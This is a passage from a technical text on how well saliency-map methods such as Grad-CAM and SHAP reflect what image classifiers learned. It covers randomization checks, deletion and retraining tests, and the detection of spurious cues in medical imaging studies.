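Adebayo and colleagues based their tests on a minimal requirement: a map that explains a trained network must depend on what the network learned.

Weight randomization tests a saliency method on a trained network and some images. In the cascading version, used in the bird example, the tester randomizes the layers cumulatively from the output to the first layer and computes a new map at each stage. In the independent version, the tester randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others at their trained values. The method fails if the new maps remain similar to the original.

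In the label randomization test, the tester shuffles the training labels and trains a new network on them until its training accuracy exceeds 95%. Since the shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, the network can reach this accuracy only by memorizing the examples. The explanation method fails the test if its maps for this network resemble its maps for a normally trained one.

Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation largely failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which takes its fine detail from Guided Backpropagation. Results were mixed for integrated gradients, which is the single-background version of the expected gradients method in SHAP software. The bird in the test photograph remained visible in the map after several stages of randomization, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost immediately. Integrated gradients multiplies gradients by the input, so the picture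 stays visible even when the gradients are noise.

The result can also depend on the measure of similarity. One common measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two images patch by patch. By this measure, the Grad-CAM maps of an Inception v3 network stayed about as close to the originals as the maps of the two methods that failed.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that SSIM favours noisy maps. For patches *A* and *B* from the two maps, one factor of SSIM is

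(2σ_AB + *C*) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + *C*)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and *C* is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the SSIM, which counts as an excellent result. The test therefore cannot separate a method's response to the weights from the noise in its maps.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should sometimes look similar before and after randomization. Cascading randomization starts at the output, so the early layers keep their trained weights at first. If those layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can respond to it either, so a faithful map should give the grass a low score both before and after randomization. In a ResNet, skip connections also carry activations past the randomized layer. When the researchers randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34,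 the network's class scores remained strongly correlated with the original scores, so a faithful map should not have changed much.

The methods' ranking reversed when researchers altered the images instead of the weights. Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed plain gradients and integrated gradients when they replaced highly scored patches with blurred copies and measured the effect on the output.

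The result also depends on the task. In many photographs, a single centred object determines the label, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) designed tasks that avoid this problem. They placed two small photographs side by side, for instance an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. It passed the test on these tasks, as did plain gradients. They conclude that the requirement may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

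A pass shows only that the map depends on the weights. A program could seed a random number generator with the weights and draw the noise as a map. It would pass because any change in the weights would change the map, but its maps would contain no usable information about the network. Grad-CAM is far better than that, but it can also pass while highlighting areas that a network cannot use, as the masked network showed.

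### Deletion and insertion

Deletion and insertion test whether the highlighted pixels affect the output. Both rank the pixels or patches by their scores on the map. Deletion replaces pixels in the original image, highest-ranked first, and records the probability of the target class after each step. Insertion starts with an empty or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order.

The usual summary is the area under the curve of probability against the share of pixels changed. Suppose the probability starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 as the tester deletes successive quarters of the image. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.25. With a worse ranking, the probabilities might be 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, giving an area of 0.55. A better ranking gives a smaller area when pixels are deleted and a larger one when they are inserted.

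The insertion and deletion tests use only the order in which a map ranks the pixels, so they cannot show whether the sizes of the scores are right. A map does well on insertion if it ranks highly some evidence that is enough for the prediction, but to do well on deletion it must also rank highly any other evidence that would be enough on its own. For example, the earlier model outputs 0.8 if an image contains a lesion or a scanner mark. A map that ranks the lesion first and the mark last does very well on insertion, because restoring the lesion immediately brings the output back to 0.8. It does badly on deletion, because the output stays at 0.8 until the mark is removed.

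The choice of replacement pixels also matters. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of integrated gradients, uses a blurred copy of the image. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each pixel of the copy is the average of a 23 by 23 square. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) notes that the curves can be sensitive to such choices, so it uses two kinds of replacement. It also uses a different measure, the smallest alteration that changes the predicted class. The method it proposes directly optimizes the areas under the insertion and deletion curves, so a good score on those curves is not independent evidence that its maps are faithful. SHAP has a milder version of this problem whenever the tester replaces pixels with the same fill that SHAP used.

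### Unfamiliar images and retraining

An image with blanked-out pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's output may fall because the image looks strange, not because it has lost important information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, accuracy dropped to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed was still there, but the original network could not use it.

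ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", tests maps by removing the pixels they score highest. The tester computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring pixels in each, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images. If accuracy on the altered test images falls more than it does after random removal, the removed pixels probably held information that was hard to replace.

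Hooker and colleagues tested the worst possible ranking on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They removed the features in ranked order, starting with the 12 useless ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but when they retrained the model it did not fall until all 12 useless features had gone.

They then tested plain gradients, integrated gradients, Guided Backpropagation and several ways of combining repeated estimates, training five networks on each of 540 altered datasets. The three basic methods did no better than random rankings. Two of the combined methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better. The comparison did not include Grad-CAM.

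Besides requiring more computation, retraining means that the tester measures a different network from the one the map explains. Suppose a network uses only the lesion, but a scanner mark appears on every scan with a lesion and on no others. A faithful map highlights the lesion and not the mark. After the tester removes the lesions and retrains, the new network can learn to use the mark, so accuracy stays high and the faithful map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant information can hide a feature's importance in this way.

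The test can also err in the opposite direction, by giving a good score to a map that does not reflect the network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, point out that the test does not measure whether a map depends on the network. If the first of two pixels always determines the label, a procedure that highlights the first pixel for every network gets the best possible score, although its maps give no information about any particular network.

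They also found that the test favours blurry maps. On a dataset of bird photographs, a retrained network was right about 71% of the time after half the pixels were removed at random, but only 28% of the time after a single random rectangle of the same area was removed. Neither pattern uses any information about the network. Removing a compact area hides more of the bird, whereas scattered removal leaves neighbouring pixels from which a network can work out what is missing.

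Blurring a finished map makes the highlighted areas more compact but cannot add information about the network. Song and colleagues blurred maps from several methods and compared average accuracy before and after. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. ROAD is a later variant of ROAR that removes pixels differently to reduce side effects. For Grad-CAM alone, the results were inconclusive, perhaps because its maps are already smooth. Smoothness could give it an advantage over methods that score single pixels, whether or not its maps are more faithful.

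### Four ways to remove a patch from a breast MRI

In September 2026, Poolpol and colleagues examined how much the replacement alone affects a deletion test. Their network classified breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. It processed each scan slice by slice with a vision transformer and classified 57% of the 116 test cases correctly. They evaluated seven saliency methods, and for the five that explain a particular class, they compared four ways to remove a patch.

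Black and white masking filled the patch with values of −10 and 10, both outside the range of any normalized test scan. Minimum-intensity replacement used the scan's darkest value. Attention masking left the pixels unchanged but excluded the patch from the transformer's attention calculation. The table gives the deletion area for a random order and three of the methods. Gradient Attention Rollout combines the attention from all the transformer's layers and weights it by gradients.

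| Order of removal | Black | White | Minimum intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Under black masking, Grad-CAM was barely better than a random order, and the two 95% confidence intervals overlapped. Under attention masking, Grad-CAM was clearly better, mainly because the random order's area rose from 0.355 to 0.512. Grad-CAM's own area hardly changed, from 0.347 to 0.336. Black patches apparently reduced the network's confidence wherever they were, so even a good map could do little better than a random one. A tester who used only black masking could have concluded that Grad-CAM's map was useless for this network.

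Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled of the four, because it removes a patch without creating an artificial image. It requires a transformer, so it cannot be used on an ordinary convolutional network. Even a transformer may not have been trained on scans with missing patches.

The attention-masking result is evidence that Grad-CAM's ranking reflected something about this network. Grad-CAM also did best in the insertion test, with an area of 0.637 against 0.505 for random. HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM on both tests, but this doesn't contradict its proof of faithfulness, which does not cover transformers. Chapagai and colleagues had considered Grad-CAM a weak explainer for their transformer, so Grad-CAM's rank seems to vary with the network and the test.

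Part of Grad-CAM's advantage came from explaining a particular class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged its maps over all three classes, using absolute gradients, its deletion area rose to 0.475, and the confidence interval again overlapped with that of the random order. This matters for comparisons with methods based on attention alone, which produce the same map for every class. The study covers one task and one network of moderate accuracy, so the ranking may not hold for other tasks or networks.

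### Agreement with radiologists

A localization test compares the map with an expert's outline. The tester can turn the map into a mask and compute its IoU with the outline, or compute the hit rate, which is the share of maps whose highest point falls inside the outline.

An early human benchmark for chest radiographs, published in 2022, led to CheXlocalize, a public set of radiographs with radiologists' outlines. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten kinds of finding, and a second group of three outlined the same findings independently. The benchmark compared seven saliency methods, applied to networks trained only on labels of which findings each image contained. Grad-CAM with a DenseNet generally did best, but on average its IoU was 24.0% lower than the second group's, and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The gap in IoU was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2%. Grad-CAM generally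 did worse on small findings and on those with long or complicated shapes. For consolidation and atelectasis, its masks matched the reference better than the second group's outlines did.

These results show how reliably Grad-CAM draws an outline, but not how faithfully it reflects what the network used. For example, the networks recognized support devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969. This means that an image with a device scored higher than one without it about 97% of the time. But Grad-CAM's average IoU with the devices was only 0.163. The overlap could be low because the maps misrepresented what the networks used, or because the networks recognized devices from a small part of them or from something nearby.

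*Rethinking Explainer Trust* (Somani and Prasad, 2025) makes a similar point about photographs. A classifier can recognize a bird from its beak or belly, so a faithful map may leave out most of the bird. Conversely, Poolpol and colleagues note that a map can cover a lesion because of the image's structure or the way the software prepared it, even if the network used something else. An expert's outline shows what the expert would look at, so a map's agreement with it measures plausibility.

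### Agreement between methods

Somani and Prasad also applied Grad-CAM, SHAP, LIME and several other saliency methods to the same ResNet-50 and found low to moderate agreement between them. On the Pascal VOC photographs, the IoU between the areas highlighted by Grad-CAM and LIME was often below 0.4. If two areas are the same size, an IoU of 0.4 means that each shares about 57% of its pixels with the other. They report similarly low overlap between other pairs of methods.

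Some of this disagreement comes from the form of the maps. Grad-CAM produces smooth patches, whereas LIME and Kernel SHAP score whole regions of similar pixels, so Grad-CAM's maps would differ from theirs at the edges even if all three methods identified the same parts of the image as important. The methods also measure different quantities, so two maps can differ even when both are calculated correctly, just as two SHAP maps can when they use different backgrounds.

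But if a user reads both maps as showing which areas the network relied on, at least one is wrong wherever they disagree. Without a true map to compare them with, the disagreement does not show which one is wrong, and both may be. A user who picks the map that looks more sensible has not tested whether it reflects the network.

Somani and Prasad treat agreement between methods as a sign of stability, not as proof that a map is correct. They suggest that a region is likely to be meaningful if several different methods highlight it. This is reasonable if the methods tend to make different errors, but related methods can make the same ones. For example, five CAM methods all highlighted the masked network's dead zone because each gives a channel a single weight for the whole image.

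### Comparison with null maps

A smooth map concentrated near the middle of the image easily outperforms a random order of pixels. Medical images often have the relevant organ in the middle, and removing one compact area can degrade the network's output more than removing scattered pixels. A stricter control is a null map, which has the same general shape as the real map but contains no information about the network.

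Karimov, Zaim Gökbay and Baş (2026), in *Confounder-Matched Deep Learning on Cardiac CT*, used two such controls. They trained a separate network for each of four regions of the heart to recognize tetralogy of Fallot, a congenital heart defect, in scans of 42 affected children and 42 unaffected children of the same sex and similar age. Grad-CAM's grid had only 4 by 4 locations, which the software enlarged to 112 by 112 pixels.

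One null map was a blurred spot in the centre, as wide as the highlighted area in the real maps. The other started as a 4 by 4 grid of random numbers, which the researchers enlarged in the same way as the Grad-CAM grid. They ran deletion and insertion for all four regions, so they compared each null map with Grad-CAM eight times.

Grad-CAM did better than the central spot in all eight comparisons, significantly in seven, so its maps contained more than a tendency to highlight the middle. It was significantly better than the enlarged noise in two comparisons, significantly worse in two and indistinguishable from it in four. For one region, it did better than the noise on deletion but worse on insertion. Karimov and colleagues therefore do not claim that the maps locate what the networks used.

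The same maps passed both randomization tests. When the researchers randomized the weights from the output down through the last convolutional block, the rank correlation between the old and new maps was −0.024, about the same as between the maps of two random networks. Training on shuffled labels reduced the correlation to 0.208. The maps clearly depended on what the networks had learned, but they did not reliably rank image areas better than noise did.

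Karimov and colleagues think the coarse grid is probably responsible, because each location spans a quarter of the region in each direction, which is wider than some defects. Another possible reason is that each location's activations depend on pixels well outside the square it covers. The map can therefore divide the score correctly among the 16 grid locations even if deleting the pixels under a highlighted location has little effect.

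The researchers got clearer results by changing the scan directly. Using a network trained on the whole heart, they covered one small cube of the scan at a time and measured the drop in the predicted probability of the defect. To allow for the importance of central tissue, they compared sites marked by physicians with other tissue at a similar distance from the centre of the same scan. For three of the four parts of the heart, covering the marked sites had 1.8 to 4.1 times as much effect as covering the comparison tissue. For the fourth, the outflow tract of the right ventricle, the ratio was 1.24, which was not statistically distinguishable from 1. The researchers filled each cube with the scan's average intensity, which may have produced images unlike the network's training data, and this could have influenced the size of these effects.

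## Whether saliency maps reveal that a model relies on a spurious cue

When a model fails on new data, people often suspect that it relied on a spurious cue and look for the cue in saliency maps. This worked for the tag on the horse photographs. It works best when the cue occupies a small, recognizable area and the user already has some idea what to look for.

### Laterality marks in COVID-19 radiographs

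In 2020, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest radiographs very accurately. Many of the groups had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks the same way. Their positive images came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and their negative images came from a single American hospital.

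The networks lost half of their predictive performance when the researchers tested them on radiographs from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler networks did no better. The drop also remained when the researchers counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. These tests suggested that the networks relied on something specific to the training sources, but did not show what it was.

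The researchers used saliency maps to identify candidate spurious cues. They computed the maps with expected gradients, the method behind SHAP's Gradient Explainer, using COVID-negative training images as the background. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted laterality marks, the letters that label the left or right side on a radiograph. These marks looked different in the two sources. Other maps highlighted the image borders, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart, which radiologists do not routinely use to assess COVID-19.

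DeGrave and colleagues checked the candidates by editing images. They swapped the laterality marks of a positive and a negative radiograph. The positive image's mark multiplied the negative image's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million (a log-odds increase of 13.85), and the negative image's mark divided the positive image's odds by about 280. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only four raised the odds by more than the mark did, and none lowered them by more. In another image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700.

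The edits are the best evidence that the networks used the marks and the position of the shoulders, but without the maps the researchers might not have thought to test those features. Neither the maps nor the edits measured how much of the lost performance came from the marks. To find that out, the researchers would have had to change the marks throughout a test set and measure performance again.

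External tests can also miss a spurious cue. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize the direction of the X-ray beam in images from both sets of hospitals. If sicker patients are more often X-rayed from the front in both sets, a network that relies on beam direction will still do well on the second set. In that case, a saliency map that highlights something outside the lungs may be the only sign of the problem.

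### A marker in a known place

Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, tested Grad-CAM on an artificial cue. (According to the preface, an AI model wrote most of the textbook under his direction.) One network learned to tell cats from automobiles using 300 small photographs of each. A second learned from the same photographs, but with a white 5-by-5-pixel square added to the top left corner of every automobile photograph. The last two columns of the table show how often the map peaked where the square was or would have been.

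| Network | Test images | Accuracy | Gradient map | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the square | Clean | 86.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Trained without the square | Marked | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the square | Clean | 63.0% | 56% | 92% |
| Trained with the square | Marked | 98.0% | 96% | 100% |

On marked images, Grad-CAM clearly distinguished the two networks. Birchfield also takes the 92% on clean images as a sign that Grad-CAM can expose a cue even in images that lack it.

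Blank maps may explain that figure. If the network finds no positive evidence for the class in a clean image, Grad-CAM clips the entire map to zero. When all values in a grid are equal, common software for finding the highest one returns the first location, the top left, so a blank map would count as a hit. Birchfield does not report how many maps were blank, but repeating the test with the square in another corner would show whether they explain the result. The plain gradient map is rarely zero everywhere, so its 56% is harder to explain this way.

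The test was also easy in one respect, because Birchfield knew where the square was and could measure hits there. He warns that such tools reveal a shortcut only if the user knows to check for it.

### Pooling many maps

Most real cues appear in different places in different images, and many occur in only a few images. If a cue appears in 2% of images, someone who looks at 20 randomly chosen maps has about a one in three chance of seeing it.

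Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, propose a way to summarize hundreds of maps, called Segment Attribution Tables. A separate segmentation model finds named parts of each image, such as "eyes" or "mane". The software then computes each part's average saliency:

*ā* = (1/|*M*|) Σ *A*(*i*, *j*), over all pixels (*i*, *j*) in *M*

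where *A* is the saliency map and *M* is the set of pixels in that part. It ranks the parts within each image by the absolute value of *ā* and averages the ranks over all images. Because it groups pixels by name, a watermark counts as the same feature whichever corner it is in.

To test this, Hinns and Martens trained networks to tell horses from zebras, adding a text watermark to a random corner of some of the zebra photographs. Every test image had a watermark. They made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network and divides it among the activations in each layer. The table gives the watermark's average rank among 12 parts, where 1 is the most important.

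| Zebra training images with a watermark | Watermark's average rank |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.50 |
| 10% | 9.74 |
| 15% | 4.98 |
| 20% | 3.88 |
| 25% | 2.27 |
| 50% | 1.92 |

At 20% and above, the watermark ranked above every part of the animal. But even at 25%, the network's accuracy differed by only 3.6 percentage points between clean and watermarked test images. Pooled maps can therefore reveal a cue before it affects accuracy much.

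But the segmentation model found watermarks because the researchers had replaced "neck" with "watermark" in its list of 12 part names for this experiment. With the original list, the table would have had no row for the watermark, however much the network relied on it. The segmentation model can also find parts without a list, but it still has to detect the cue as a separate part.

In a second experiment, Hinns and Martens used photographs of actions that usually happen in one kind of place, such as climbing on rock. They compared a network trained on these photographs with one whose training data included more varied settings. The person ranked slightly higher in the second network, at 1.91 against 2.25 for climbing, 3.88 against 4.21 for diving and 3.87 against 4.32 for fishing (lower numbers are higher ranks). The second network was also trained on cropped and flipped copies, so the varied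 settings may not account for the whole difference.

### Cues the user does not suspect

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on images that showed every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest, so the background was a spurious cue that covered most of the image. The network then classified 97% of empty backgrounds as the matching animal, which shows it had learned the cue.

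They computed maps with 15 methods, including Kernel SHAP and expected gradients but not Grad-CAM, and measured each map's structural similarity (SSIM) to two reference maps. Kernel SHAP scored 0.58 and expected gradients 0.63 against the reference that gave all the importance to the background. The two methods scored 0.78 and 0.85 against the other reference, which weighted the background by each method's own map of the same background without an animal. The researchers conclude that the methods can identify this cue.

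The second reference is a weak test because it is built partly from the output of the method being tested. VarGrad, which measures how much gradients vary when noise is added to the image, scored 0.98 on the second reference, the best result, but only 0.075 on the first. For the two SHAP methods, however, both references support the same conclusion.

People learned less from the maps. In the same study, 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw images, predictions and maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier. For a normal network, the median rating was 4 with plain gradients, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For a network that relied on backgrounds, the medians were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the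 network.

Two years later, the group tested what happens when the user does not know the cue, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022). They used hand radiographs, knee radiographs and photographs of dogs, and added one of three cues to a single class in the training data: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They called a network biased if adding the cue to images of other classes changed the prediction to the cue's class more than 85% of the time. In a normal network, the prediction changed this way less than 10% of the time for every cue.

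They tested four gradient-based methods, again without Grad-CAM and this time without SHAP. The table gives the SSIM scores for hand radiographs and the hospital tag.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased network's map of a tagged image, and an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network's map of a tagged image, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
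| Biased and normal networks' maps of the same untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the maps highlight the tag when the network uses it. But the values in the second row are only 0.09 to 0.21 lower, even though the normal network ignores the tag. A sharp, bright tag tends to show up on these maps whether or not the network uses it, so a user who sees it highlighted may wrongly conclude that the network relies on it.

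The third row represents a user who has only untagged images. A high score means that the biased network's maps look normal, so the user would not notice a problem. Guided Backpropagation's maps looked much like the normal network's. The other three methods scored low, which means weak similarity on the researchers' scale, yet the researchers conclude that these maps do not reveal the cue either. The scores alone do not establish this. Noise also lowers SSIM, and the table does not show how much the maps of two normal networks would differ.

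The conclusion is still reasonable for a user who has only one network and no unbiased version to compare it with. Even if the bias changes the map, this gives the user little warning if they can't see what the map would have looked like without it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to evaluate explanations for detecting spurious cues and argues, more optimistically, that some may be effective even when the cue is unknown.

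A user study by Adebayo and colleagues provides more direct evidence. About half of its 200 participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants who saw only a biased network's predictions gave it a median rating of 4 out of 5, whether or not they had been told about possible spurious cues. With SmoothGrad maps, the median was 3 in both groups, so the maps made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the network.

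Only one group clearly rejected it, with a median of 2. These participants knew about the cues and saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept the user defines with example images. TCAV can measure dependence on a hospital tag only if someone has thought to collect pictures of hospital tags.

Users who already suspect a particular cue have a better idea of which maps to make. If they suspect that the model relies on a tag in radiographs, they can choose images that contain the tag, make maps for the class associated with it and check whether the tag is highlighted. They can then remove the tag and check whether the output changes, which also guards against false alarms. Users who don't suspect a cue may choose images that lack it or make maps for a class it does not affect. Even with the right image and class, the highlighted corner of a radiograph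 may contain a tag, a shoulder and the image border, and the map does not distinguish between them.

### Cues without a location

The blurred background was the hardest cue to detect in the 2022 experiments. None of the four methods reliably showed that a network relied on blur, even when the researchers knew about it.

For example, suppose an image is a row of six pixels with a lesion in the middle two. A network ignores the lesion and measures only the image's sharpness, by adding up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. We can compute SHAP's credit for each pixel against a black background, where every pixel is 0.

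| Image | Pixels | Network's score | SHAP credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0, 0, 8, 8, 0, 0 | 128 | 0, 0, 64, 64, 0, 0 |
| Blurred | 0, 4, 8, 8, 4, 0 | 64 | 0, 0, 32, 32, 0, 0 |

In both images, the lesion receives all the attribution, and the two maps are identical after rescaling. The calculation is correct, since the lesion is the only thing in the image that can look sharp or blurred. But another network could recognize the lesion by adding up the brightness of the middle two pixels and multiplying by eight, and its map would be the same. A radiologist would approve of both networks' maps, although the first network's score halves on a scanner that produces blurrier images and the second's does not change.

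Contrast is similar. It is a relation between light and dark areas, so a map of its effect tends to highlight the anatomy where they meet. A change in resolution mostly affects edges and fine detail, which also belong to the anatomy. Noise texture may be present everywhere, and if a network uses it everywhere, a faithful map highlights no particular place. Grad-CAM's grid is also usually much too coarse to show the texture. In each case, the map can show where the network picked up the cue, but not which property of those pixels it used.

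Cues like these occur in real data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks trained to respond to a single property, such as sharpness. If such a network can tell the positive images in a dataset from the negative ones, that property is a potential shortcut. The researchers found that both sharpness and contrast were potential shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 radiographs, but neither was in three collections curated by medical professionals. This shows that a network could learn these cues from COVIDx, but not that any particular network did. To check whether a network relies on sharpness, one can blur or sharpen whole test images and measure how much its output changes.

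For the lesion segmenter at the second hospital, which has a weaker scanner, these are among the most likely cues.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Readers may not become wary of a model even when the map clearly shows a spurious cue. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomized survey of hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw a model's predictions with image-based explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone.

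Each participant read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two came without a model's prediction, so that the researchers could measure how well the participants did on their own. Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased.

The participants' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with an ordinary model and its explanations. The biased models made them considerably less accurate, and the explanations did not restore their accuracy. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that these explanations clearly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The participants were not radiologists, who might have noticed sooner that a map was highlighting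 bone when the task was to detect pneumonia.

More recent evidence also gives little reason to think that adding saliency maps to predictions helps much. The 2026 systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. The increase from adding the maps was not statistically significant. The study measured diagnostic accuracy, so it does not show whether the surgeons would have noticed a model that relied on a spurious cue.

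## What saliency maps show when images come from a new source

When a hospital adopts a network trained elsewhere, the network's weights stay the same, so any change in its saliency maps comes from the new images or from how the user computes the maps. People hope such changes will reveal which predictions are wrong, or at least that the incoming images have changed. There is better evidence for using the maps to monitor large groups of images than to catch single errors.

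### How a map changes when the network does not

In a classifier with global average pooling, Grad-CAM's channel weights at the last convolutional layer are constants, so a new scanner can change the map only by changing the activations. In most other networks, the gradients that determine these weights depend on the image, so a new scanner can change the weights too.

Some harmful changes leave the map looking the same. Suppose the last layer has a 2 by 2 grid, the bias is −2 and the values in the class activation map add up to 12. The score is then −2 + 12/4 = 1, and the network reports a finding if the score is above 0. If a scanner with weaker contrast halves every activation, the values add up to 6, the score drops to −0.5 and the network misses the finding. But Grad-CAM software rescales each map to its own maximum, so the two overlays are identical.

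With SHAP, the user also has to choose whether the background images come from the old source or the new one. For a linear model with independent features, the credit for a feature is *a*(*x* − μ), where *a* is the feature's weight, *x* its value and μ its average in the background. Suppose the feature is brightness, with a weight of 1 and an average of 10 at the first hospital and 14 at the second. In a scan of average brightness from the second hospital, brightness gets a credit of 4 with the first hospital's background and 0 with the second's. Anyone who wants to detect a change by comparing maps should therefore keep the background fixed, because switching to the new hospital's images removes the average difference between the hospitals.

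### Testing maps at three sites

In November 2026, Chapagai and colleagues published a large test of whether saliency maps reveal individual errors at a new hospital. They trained the DenseNet and the vision transformer described earlier on ChestX-ray14, a collection of radiographs from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They tested both networks on 21,834 other NIH radiographs, 720 from Stanford Hospital (the CheXpert collection) and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi (VinDr-CXR).

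Each network made 303,768 decisions, one for each pair of a radiograph and a possible finding, such as an enlarged heart. A network flagged a finding when its output exceeded a threshold chosen on NIH data. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the network and the site, so there were many errors to detect.

The thresholds transferred badly. The DenseNet caught 42.4% of the cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford. It still ranked Stanford radiographs with edema above those without it fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.83, but most of the scores for edema were below the old threshold, as in the 2 by 2 example.

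To judge thousands of maps automatically, the researchers needed a number for how plausible each one looked. They used anatomical enrichment:

*E* = [Σ *L*(*u*) over *R* / Σ *L*(*u*) over the whole image] / [|*R*| / |Ω|]

Here *L*(*u*) is the map's value at pixel *u*, and *R* is the chest region, which software outlines around the lungs and heart with a small margin. |*R*| and |Ω| are the numbers of pixels in the chest region and in the whole image. If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 90% of the map's total, *E* is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. A map spread evenly over the image has an *E* of 1. Dividing by the chest's share of the image matters because hospitals frame the chest differently.

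The researchers specified three hypotheses before the analysis:

- H1: for the same finding, maps of flagged findings have lower enrichment at a new hospital than at the NIH.
- H2: correct flags have higher enrichment than wrong ones.
- H3: at a new hospital, adding enrichment to the network's confidence improves the detection of errors.

They computed Grad-CAM maps for all decisions, and LIME and SHAP maps for the flags on up to 500 radiographs per site. They always used 50 NIH radiographs as the SHAP background. For the transformer, they trusted LIME and SHAP more than Grad-CAM.

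### Maps as warnings of single errors

The maps often missed the finding itself. Grad-CAM had a hit rate of 57.5% on the outlined Stanford findings with the DenseNet, the better of the two networks on this measure, compared with 88.8% for radiologists who marked the most representative point.

A poorly placed map could still be useful if it accompanied wrong predictions more often than correct ones. The researchers tested this with a second AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct flag has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the score separates correct flags from wrong ones no better than chance.

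They compared enrichment with the margin, which is how far the network's output is above the threshold. They also fitted a logistic model using the margin and how closely the network's outputs for a radiograph and its mirror image agreed, then added enrichment to see whether it improved the model. The table gives the results for the DenseNet's flags.

| Site | Enrichment alone | Margin alone | Change from adding enrichment to the combined model |
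|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

For the transformer, enrichment alone scored between 0.522 and 0.536, and adding it changed the combined model's score by less than 0.005 at every site. From the confidence intervals, the researchers rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either network at any site.

Nearly all the DenseNet's maps were concentrated on the chest, whether the flag was right or wrong. Fewer than 3% of its flags had an enrichment below 1. Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false positive comes from strong evidence for the finding, which lies in the chest just as it does for a true positive.

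Confidence was a modest guide to which flags were wrong, but a better one than enrichment. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the DenseNet's flags were wrong. This fell to 42.1% among the half with the largest margins and to 50.3% among the half with the highest enrichment.

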